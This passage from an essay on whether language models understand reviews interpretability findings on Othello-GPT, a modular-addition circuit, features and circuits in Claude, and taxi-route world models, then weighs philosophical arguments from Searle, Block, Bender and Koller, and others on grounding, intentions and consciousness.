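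Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the model's activations. Always guessing that a square is empty is wrong about 47% of the time. The simple probes described above were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of units were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the model's best layer. These probes were still wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, so they could not have been computing the board state on their own.

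For the intervention, the team altered the activations so that the probe read one square differently, for instance with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. They had to repeat the change in several layers because later layers partly restored the original board. If the model relied on this internal board, it should now predict the legal moves on the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Measured against the altered board, its original predictions contained an average of 2.68 mistakes. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 mistakes compared with 2.59. The model could not have seen those positions in training, so this result is hard to explain unless the model uses an internal board.

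*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, explained why the simple probes had failed. Li's team had tested for whether each disc was black or white, but the model records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. Beckmann and Queloz report that simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" read the board almost perfectly. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. That is an "exclusive or" of "mine" and "white to move", which a simple probe cannot compute from the two because it only takes a weighted sum.

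The result holds for other models too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and found that different models had learned very similar features.

In a 2024 investigation described by Beckmann and Queloz, Lin and colleagues found that Othello-GPT works out the board using many local rules rather than one compact procedure. One rule updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other units detect specific patterns that make a move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has gone and make edge squares more likely near the end. Nanda's team found that the model seems to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler methods are good enough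 by then.

Some of this repetition is unavoidable. A programmer can write one rule about trapped discs and apply it to every square, but this network can't reuse the same few weights 60 times, so it needs separate versions for different parts of the board. The clock neurons are different because they improve the model's predictions without using the board. Krakauer and colleagues, whose five conditions for emergence include compact internal representations, would want a short description of how the system works, and the 64 squares of Othello-GPT's internal board provide only part of one.

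### A network that learned to add on a circle

A much smaller network did learn a compact general method for modular addition, and researchers have worked out almost exactly what that method is. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12.

Networks trained on this task often show grokking. The network soon gets all its training examples right but fails on new ones. For a long time nothing seems to change, and then it quite suddenly starts to get the new ones right too. One researcher discovered this after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

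In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible addition problems, and the network saw the answers to 30% of them. It had memorised these after about 1,400 passes through the examples, but it did well on the rest only after around 10,000 passes.

The method it ended up with treats numbers as rotations. Write p for the size of the loop, a and b for the numbers to add, and k for a whole number that sets how fast the rotation goes. The network works as follows:

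1. It turns a and b into the angles 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, and stores the cosine and sine of each.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. If A and B are the angles, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. For every possible answer c, it rotates back by the angle for c, which gives cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is 1, the highest value a cosine can have, when c equals a + b modulo p.
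4. It repeats this for several values of k and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

The days of the week make a small example, with p = 7 and Sunday as day 0. To find the day four days after Friday, we need 5 + 4 modulo 7. With k = 1, the cosines of the angles for 5 and 4 are about −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, and a similar calculation gives a sine of 0.97. These belong to the angle for 2, because a full turn takes us back to where we started. Step 3 then gives every day a score:

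| Possible answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Sunday) | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 (Monday) | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2 (Tuesday)** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.0** |
| 3 (Wednesday) | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 (Thursday) | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 (Friday) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 (Saturday) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

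With k = 1 alone, Monday and Wednesday score fairly close to Tuesday. On a loop of 113 the gap is much smaller, because the right answer would score 1 and the numbers on either side of it 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

The team tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Its predictions got much worse when they removed any of the five rotations from its output, and slightly better when they removed everything else. The output also depended almost entirely on ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each rotation. Without those directions, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability. Ten numbers are therefore enough to predict what hundreds of units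 will do together, which is the kind of coarse-grained description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

The same methods explain grokking. Throughout training, the team measured how well the network did with only the five rotations and how well it did without them. The rotations began to replace memorisation after about 1,400 passes, while the score on new sums stayed low. That score jumped between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost what it had memorised. Training penalised large weights, which favoured the circuit (connected parts that together carry out an identifiable calculation) because it needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Without this penalty or something similar, the network kept relying on memorisation. Millière and Buckner point out that progress was continuous in each phase, so a sudden rise in a score can hide a gradual change inside the network.

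*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that networks trained with other settings had learned circuits other than the circle for the same task, and argues that the different circuits share a more abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the rotations arise from random starting weights. It compares the process to a lottery, in which some rotation speeds start with an advantage by chance.

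This is very good evidence that training can replace memorised answers with a general method, but the method only works for a loop of 113. Someone who understands modular addition can switch to a loop of 112 immediately, whereas this network would need retraining. Woodward's test is whether a system can work out what would have happened if things had been different. The network passes it for changes to the numbers being added, a and b, but not for a change to the size of the loop, p.

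### Features and circuits in Claude

Language models are far harder to study, partly because they represent more features than a layer has units. The directions for different features therefore overlap, which is called superposition. If two directions are 60° apart, a strength of 10 on one shows up as 5 on the other. Superposition also means that a single unit contributes to many features, so studying units one by one reveals little.

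Researchers separate the features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations of one layer. The autoencoder has many more units than that layer, but a penalty keeps almost all of them at zero for any given text. The few active units often correspond to things people can recognise. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to identify millions of features in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet.

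One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it became active when text in various languages named or described the bridge, and when the model received a picture of it. It reached its full strength only for this bridge, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. The researchers then held it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model would normally have said it had none, but it now replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its own towers and cables.

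The experiment shows that the feature affects what Claude writes and that it links many descriptions of one thing. But the feature was set to ten times its maximum, far outside normal use, so the result is weak evidence of how much it matters in an ordinary conversation. Sparse autoencoders can also mislead, since Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that they find apparently meaningful features even in networks with random weights. This is one reason to test features with interventions.

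In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced whole circuits in a later model, Claude 3.5, by following how features activated or suppressed one another as the model produced an answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe how the model added 36 and 59. One route estimated the sum at roughly 92. Other routes computed its last digit, one of them from the last digits of the two numbers alone, since 6 + 9 ends in 5. Claude answered 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

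The researchers also asked Claude how it had done the sum. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing like this had appeared in the circuit. Claude had read many explanations like this written by people, but it had learned to add by a separate process. The mistake means that we cannot find out how a model works by asking it. It does not show that Claude doesn't understand addition, because people also give wrong accounts of how they reached a conclusion.

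The circuit itself is harder to interpret. The route for last digits works equally well for 136 + 259, so the routes are not a list of memorised sums, but they are not a single rule either. The model also combines routes when it recalls facts. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route makes all sports more likely, while another goes from Jordan's name to basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers on "the massive complexity underlying the model's responses even in relatively simple contexts", and compare it to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly elaborate way. Both models are much weaker than the Claude models of late 2026, so we can't infer from these shortcuts or this complexity how a model proves new theorems.

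### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to argue that language models have some of the organisation that understanding requires. Since they treat understanding as a grasp of connections, they distinguish three kinds by what is connected with what:

| Kind | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Conceptual** | Different descriptions or appearances of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
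| **State-of-the-world** | Things and properties, so as to represent facts that may change | Othello-GPT's internal board; Jordan and basketball |
| **Principled** | Many separate facts, through one rule that covers them all | The circuit for modular addition |

The examples vary in strength. The addition circuit is the best understood, but it comes from a network that does nothing else. Othello-GPT's world is also very simple, with 64 squares and no hidden information. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from a real chatbot, but it is evidence of only the most basic kind of understanding. No single network in the table has been shown to have all three.

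Beckmann and Queloz are also cautious about what these findings imply for ordinary conversations. They compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. For example, researchers have found a circuit that correctly judges whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the premises say. The argument that all dogs are reptiles, all reptiles can fly, and therefore all dogs can fly is valid, but other mechanisms respond to how implausible the statements are and can outweigh the circuit. People also mistake implausible arguments for invalid ones, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut and override it in favour of a simpler, more general explanation.

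In 2025, Merullo and colleagues looked for weights in a language model that matter a great deal for a few inputs but hardly at all on average. When they removed these weights, the model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage in front of it. This suggests that recitation and reasoning depend on partly different mechanisms in the same model, so whether the model understands may vary from one question to another, even on the same subject.

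### Whether a feature is about anything

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still deny that the features stand for anything. Any system that predicts text about bridges well must contain an internal state that varies with whether the text is about a bridge, because that is an efficient way to predict it. This correlation does not make the state *about* bridges. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with a climate simulation. A program could find jet streams in the simulation's numbers, but nobody thinks the simulation understands jet streams.

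Beckmann and Queloz reply partly by citing interventions, which show that the model uses the feature. Interventions alone aren't enough, because changing the winds that make up a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated weather. They therefore add that Othello-GPT's board has a simple, readable form, and that its features are arranged rather like the squares of a real board, though they have not shown that the model uses this arrangement. They also cite Mollo and Millière, who argue that training gives a state a function. Training keeps the bridge feature because it helps the model predict text about the bridge, so activating it for something else counts as a mistake. The simulated jet stream has no comparable function.

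The experiments establish which structure a network has learned and whether it uses that structure. But the addition network would have exactly the same weights if its 113 tokens stood for positions on a dial instead of numbers. Whether learning and using a structure is enough to make a network's states about numbers, bridges or anything else depends on what makes any state about something, which philosophers dispute.

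### Good predictions without a good map

A network can predict very well without having learned how its subject works. In one hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its moves will be legal in more than 99% of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to show that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of an internal model of the game.

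Researchers trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random wandering. All gave a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current location from their activations. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

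The team then tested whether each network allowed the same continuations, as it should, after two routes that ended at the same corner and had the same destination. On this test, where a perfect map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the team drew a map from the random-walk network's directions, the map contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. To simulate detours, the team also replaced some turns with random legal ones. Replacing 10% of the turns cut the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of the turns were replaced.

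Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in chatbots. GPT-4, then one of the best models, solved every fully specified puzzle about three people in three seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, but Isaac Newton found the law behind them, in which the force of gravity is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned Newton's law or could only predict orbits, as Kepler could, the team trained it a little further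 to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

The positions may not have contained everything the network needed to calculate the force, because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. But a network that had learned Newton's law could still have got the effect of distance right. The team also retrained Othello models to draw the board. The boards they drew often had mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones, which suggests that the models had originally learned just enough about the board to predict legal moves.

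Behaviour alone can also make a network look worse than it is. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the taxi network with the imaginary flyovers, which had learned from random walks. For each intersection, they took the network's average activations there and subtracted its average over all intersections. The resulting features identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used these features, the team removed the one for the taxi's current location and added the one for another corner close to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then made the right turn for the new corner. It never made that turn without the change, and made it only 8% of the time when the team used a random corner's feature.

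The network also has a feature that represents the direction of the destination. When the team removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant places. The network has separate mechanisms for following the streets and for choosing which way to go.

The strange routes arose because the network sometimes lost track of the taxi's position, even though its internal map was good. Its features for more than 4,500 intersections overlap heavily. The closest neighbour of a typical feature is only 48° away, so activating one activates the other about two-thirds as strongly. The signal for the correct intersection is usually still the strongest. But when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, that signal weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. Most of these errors do no harm,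 because intersections with the same legal turns have similar features. When the team strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With forced detours, the share of successful rides rose only from 63% to 72%, so losing track of the taxi's position was not the network's only problem.

This network is a real-life version of the student whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it. On a model-based account, the map is strong evidence that the network understands the layout of Manhattan, but on an ability-based account, its failures on unfamiliar routes are evidence against this, although it fails far less often than the reconstructed map suggested. Language models may have the same weakness. Lepori and colleagues (2026), cited by Beckmann and colleagues, found that models can build a representation from information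 in a prompt and then fail to use it.

The accurate map did not appear in every taxi network. In the one trained on shortest routes, the team could identify only 13% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and most of the connecting streets were missing too. The original criticism still applies to that network, which found the shortest path on 97% of new trips without a good map of the city.

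## Stomachs, lookup tables and which complex systems understand

According to the emergence argument, a brain can understand English although no neuron does. If the argument also implied that any sufficiently complex system could understand something, it would prove too much. A stomach, a hurricane and an economy all consist of enormous numbers of interacting parts, but hardly anyone thinks that a hurricane understands anything.

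The argument rules out only one bad reason for denying that a whole understands, so it doesn't imply that a hurricane understands. There are better reasons to deny that, such as that a hurricane cannot use words or connect one fact with another. The objection does work against the claim that a language model understands *because* it is complex, since a hurricane is complex too. Anyone who thinks that some complex systems understand and others don't has to explain the difference.

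### The stomach and the thermostat

Searle's objection to the systems reply was that if running a program with the right inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, stomachs, hearts and livers would understand too, because they can also be described as running programs. He did not accept that the room differs from a stomach because it takes in information rather than food. He argued that Chinese is only squiggles to the man in the room and counts as information only because other people interpret it, and that they could interpret a meal as information too.

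People could interpret a stomach as answering questions, but they would have to supply the answers themselves. Suppose someone lets a slice of bread stand for "What is 2 + 3?" and the resulting level of acid stand for "5". To ask the stomach for 7 + 8, they must choose another meal and decide that whatever the stomach does next means "15", so they must already know the answer. The Chinese room, by contrast, answers new questions in a language whose meanings people fixed long before. This is a principled difference between the two, although it does not show that the room understands.

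Searle's other example came from John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who had written that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle asked readers to consider what a piece of metal on the wall would need to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure. He held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. If minds were everywhere, he argued, a science of the mind could not explain what is special about them. He also insisted that the difference between systems with minds and those without must lie in the systems themselves, since otherwise anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

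These are reasonable demands, but you can meet them without denying that computers could understand. A thermostat responds to one quantity by turning one switch on or off. A person who believes the room is cold might shut a window, put on a jumper or suspect that the thermostat is broken. Knowing what the person believes helps you predict these responses. If you say the thermostat "believes" it is cold, you add nothing to the fact that its switch closes below 19°C.

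### Emergence as a non-explanation

Calling something emergent does not explain it either. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people said "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" as if that accounted for intelligence. He suggested replacing the word with "magic" and checking whether the sentence conveys any less. The usual definition, he argued, fits everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent adds almost no information about it. Likewise, he argued, learning that intelligence is emergent does not help anyone make new predictions about how minds behave.

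Yudkowsky did not object to saying that one thing emerges *from* another if a specific model follows. For example, gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, and general relativity specifies exactly how. The four-unit memory is a smaller example, because its weights and updating rule are enough to calculate which pattern it will recall. "Understanding emerges from the network" comes with no such calculation, so it does not explain how a language model answers a question.

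He overstated how widely the word applies, at least under the definition used here. A stone's weight, for instance, is not emergent. The word can also be useful without explaining anything. If you learn that a traffic jam emerged from hundreds of drivers each braking slightly, you know not to look for a crash further along the road, but you still need a model of how drivers react to predict the next jam.

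### People born without a cerebellum

The brain provides a test of whether the sheer number of parts matters. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports an average of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, of which only 16 billion, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex. Nearly all the others are in the cerebellum, a much smaller structure at the back of the head best known for coordinating movement.

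These figures are less certain than they look. The total comes from the brains of just four men aged 50 to 71, as *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* explains. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. But even if the total were 61 billion and the cortex had 21 billion, the highest average among three other studies, the cortex would have only about a third of the brain's neurons. We can be fairly confident that most neurons are in the cerebellum, but its share may not be exactly 80%.

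A few people are born with almost no cerebellum. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, a case study, reports that many die early, that small remnants of the cerebellum usually remain, and that the evidence about survivors is scarce and inconsistent. Survivors have movement problems of varying severity. In 2014 doctors in China described a woman who was 24 when a scan showed she had no cerebellum. She could understand speech and express herself, although she slurred her words. Her mother said she was six before people could understand her speech and seven before she walked without help.

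Someone born without a cerebellum can therefore learn to speak, but the loss is far from harmless. This woman could understand language without most of the neurons other people have, so the number of neurons cannot be what matters most. The cerebellum may still contribute to understanding in people who have one. *Small but Mighty* argues that it has a role in thought, partly because its outer regions expanded in evolution together with the areas of the cortex that combine different kinds of information. A brain that grows without a cerebellum may also organise itself differently.

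Wiring is one likely reason that the cerebellum's many neurons contribute so little to understanding. The cerebellum repeats a similar small circuit many times, with few direct connections between distant copies, whereas distant areas of the cortex constantly exchange signals. This fits the idea that organisation matters more than size, but it doesn't show what kind of organisation understanding requires. It also means that a language model's trillion weights alone are not a reason to think it understands.

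### Block's lookup table

A system might also behave intelligently without the right organisation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Programmers list every one in which the machine's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When you reply, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

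The machine would respond sensibly to anything you typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. Block compares it to a man whose chess games are brilliant but aren't evidence that he is, because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. If that is right, an account of understanding that considers only what a system says cannot be correct. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, replied that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Its behaviour does differ from a person's in some ways. For example, the table runs out after an hour, and it contains nothing about events since the programmers finished.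 Block had already answered that people can't talk for ever either, and that someone stranded on an island for 25 years could still be intelligent despite knowing nothing of recent events.

The table would have to be unimaginably large. Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the number of conversations is

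(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. He also suggests ways to save space, such as limiting the vocabulary to 850 words, but admits that they only postpone the problem.

His reply is good as far as the definition goes, but size matters a great deal for real machines. No real machine could contain the table, so one that talks sensibly for an hour on any topic you choose must use some more general method, as a language model must when it predicts a new passage. Good conversation is therefore much better evidence about a real system than about Block's imaginary one. It is still not proof, because the machine could combine general methods with stored phrases and tricks, and Block himself describes such a hybrid.

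The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid such an explosion of possibilities. Adding this requirement to the definition would exclude the lookup table. Block points out that the definition would then refer to the machine's inner workings, which is the point he wanted people to accept.

Block also imagines a machine that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to control a robot that acts like you. He thinks this machine would not be intelligent, but his case is weaker here. Unlike the table, the machine reproduces every step in your brain's activity, so it raises the same dispute as the brain made of water pipes.

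### Internal models that guide behaviour

The stomach and the lookup table show that neither complexity nor good answers can be the whole story. Philosophers have proposed several further conditions, and the systems discussed so far meet different ones:

| | Internal model that guides behaviour | Links to the world | Intentions | Conscious experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hurricane** | No | No | No | Presumably not |
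| **Stomach** | No | Yes, for some signals | No | Presumably not |
| **Thermostat** | A single reading | Yes | No | Presumably not |
| **Block's table** | No | Through its programmers | Only its programmers' | Presumably not |
| **Person** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Language model** | In some tested cases | Disputed | Disputed | Unknown |

Chen and colleagues illustrate the value of an internal model with two programs that predict how far an object falls. One, called LOOK-UP, stores measurements for particular times. The other, called EQUATION, uses the formula

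d = ½gt²

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On an imagined test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But if LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds, it can't say how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds. EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 31 metres. It represents how distance depends on time, which is a good reason to say that it captures more about falling objects despite its lower score.

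This condition excludes Block's table and the hurricane. The thermostat is a harder case, because the bend in its metal strip corresponds to the temperature and controls the heating. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, would exclude it by requiring a model to cover a sizeable part of our everyday concepts and the relations between them. A list that only pairs "dog" with "Hund" and "cat" with "Katze" covers too little to be an English–German dictionary, and for the same reason a water clock does not understand time. Søgaard admits that there is no exact point at which a model covers enough. He also counts a large database of facts as a world model. It therefore matters that the model guides what the system does, because a database does nothing with its facts until someone looks them up.

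It is less clear whether an economy understands anything. When a coffee harvest fails, the price rises and millions of people drink less coffee without knowing why. A price is more like a thermostat's reading than a model of agriculture. But Chen and colleagues allow that understanding could belong to a group, and they treat "Does the scientific community understand consciousness?" as a sensible question. To show that an economy understood something, one would need to find a model that belonged to the economy as a whole and not just to the people in it.

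People have internal models of many things. Researchers have found such models in some artificial networks and shown that the networks use them, though other networks predict well without a good model. Critics of this condition say that having a model is not enough for understanding, because the model might not represent anything.

### Links to the world

Searle's critics at Yale answered this worry with the robot reply, which proposed putting the computer inside a robot that could see through a camera, walk about and hammer nails. Searle observed that this concedes his main point, since it admits that handling symbols is not enough without causal contact with the world. He accepted that we would find it "irresistible" to credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with a mind, but said we would stop doing so once we learned that a program explained everything it did. This assumes that a program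 and a mind are rival explanations, which is the mistake behind many claims that a model is "just" doing arithmetic.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually starts replying to one of them while pretending to be the other. It copes well with small talk. But when the islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to say, because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

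Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour has not held up well. A current language model can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because its training text contains far more about them than two islanders' chatter would. But Bender and Koller also argued that even the octopus's successful messages mean something only because the islander reads meaning into them, and better advice does not refute that claim.

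In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that an internal state must meet two requirements to be about something. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. It must also have survived evolution, learning or training because carrying that information was useful. Language models can meet the information requirement through the people who wrote their training text, much as most of us know about quarks only from books and teachers. They can meet the usefulness requirement through further training that rewards true answers. A state that tracks which city is Australia's capital survives this training because it helps the model to say "Canberra", and whether that answer is right depends on a fact about Australia. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough by itself in a limited domain such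 as a board game.

A camera or a body is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A language model that sends commands to a separate robot arm gains no understanding just because the arm moves. By contrast, the training of recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics combines images, body positions and actions. This training preserves some internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings successfully.

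These requirements exclude the hurricane, whose states have no such history, but not the thermostat, whose makers chose the metal strip for its response to temperature, or the stomach, which evolved to signal when it is full. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière objected that a thermometer "correlates with temperature without understanding temperature". The two can accept this, because they don't claim that a system with meaningful states must understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding answers the objection that a model's internal map could not be about anything, but leaves open whether the map is good enough.

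A story from Chen and colleagues makes it plausible that history matters to understanding. An AI therapist learns about a patient called Alex over many conversations. It has never talked to another woman, Alex B., but she is so similar to Alex that talking to her instead would have left it in exactly the same state. If you think the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., you think understanding depends partly on the past.

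Søgaard objects to the view that only training with human feedback connects words to things. Suppose a model is already so good that this training leaves every weight unchanged. On this view, the model would understand language only after the training, even though it was identical before, and the same would be true of copies made before and after. Søgaard finds this absurd. A defender could reply that history matters, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still not money. But history cannot be enough by itself, because a network that had learned only to put capital letters after full stops would have the same connection to the people who wrote its training text as a good model has.

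Søgaard thinks that internal structure and outside links both help determine what words refer to. Structure may be enough for colour words, whereas names depend more on who passed them on. Researchers have lined up the word maps of two languages using only their shape and extracted a bilingual dictionary, with no translations to start from. This would be impossible if a large map fitted every subject equally well, as the little map of three animals seemed to. Søgaard adds that this alignment connects one representation with another, which is weaker than a connection with the world.

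### Intentions

An ant crawling across sand might happen to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window", but it would not have said anything about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that chatbots are in the same position. Their argument is short:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions.
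2. Language models do not have such intentions.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models are meaningless.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in the window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, although it would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. Her intention therefore seems to determine what she said. They extend this to all words, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages and something must determine which one the speaker is using.

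People pass this test, and hurricanes, stomachs and thermostats fail it. Whether language models pass depends largely on how much an intention requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that Sita have one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and that the right one cause her to say "bat". She does not have to be able to describe any of this. They argue that a language model can't meet even these requirements, partly because it represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever meaning is relevant.

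That is true only at the start of the calculation. Once attention has added information from the surrounding words, the numbers for "bat" differ between "A frightened bat flew out" and "A wooden bat broke". By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard, then, a model might have simple intentions, and researchers could look for them by intervening on its activations.

They have a better argument about a community whose language has the same sentences as English but completely different meanings. If the texts were the same, a model trained on either language would end up with the same weights and give the same answers, so its answers do not seem to depend on what the words mean. It would be hard to keep the texts the same, since people who used "bat" for spoons would be unlikely to write that bats sleep upside down in caves unless many other words changed their meanings too. But even if the texts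 were the same, a child in that community would see different things than an English-speaking child when people said "bat", while a model trained only on text would get the same input. The example shows why links to the world matter, but gives little reason to think that intentions in particular do.

Other philosophers deny that a speaker needs a specific intention. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when in fact Gödel did. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. Mandelkern and Linzen think she can refer to him because she picked up his name from people who used it, and that a language model can do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. As Saul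 Kripke pointed out, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor when they use it.

Even if this is right, it is possible to understand something without meaning anything. A person who reads a novel in silence understands it without intending to tell anybody anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still deny that a model understands what it reads, because they think it has no beliefs about what words mean. That objection is about the model's internal representations, not its intentions.

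### Conscious experience

Searle later argued, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could, at least in principle, become conscious. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, because she could wake up and think about it. Nothing in a stomach could become conscious. If he is right and understanding is a mental state, a system that can never be conscious understands nothing, however well it behaves and whatever models it contains.

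This condition would exclude stomachs, thermostats and lookup tables, provided that none of them is conscious. People meet it, though they are unaware of most of the processing behind their understanding. When you read that a trophy didn't fit in a suitcase because it was too big, you know at once that "it" means the trophy, usually without noticing that you had to work it out. Searle can accept this because he requires only that the resulting thought could be conscious, not every step leading to it.

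Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. The argument uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, and access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of the mind at once. For example, if you learn that a shop closes at five, you can say so, plan your walk around it and notice when a sign contradicts it. Masley holds that understanding sometimes needs such access, but that current models can have it without any experience.

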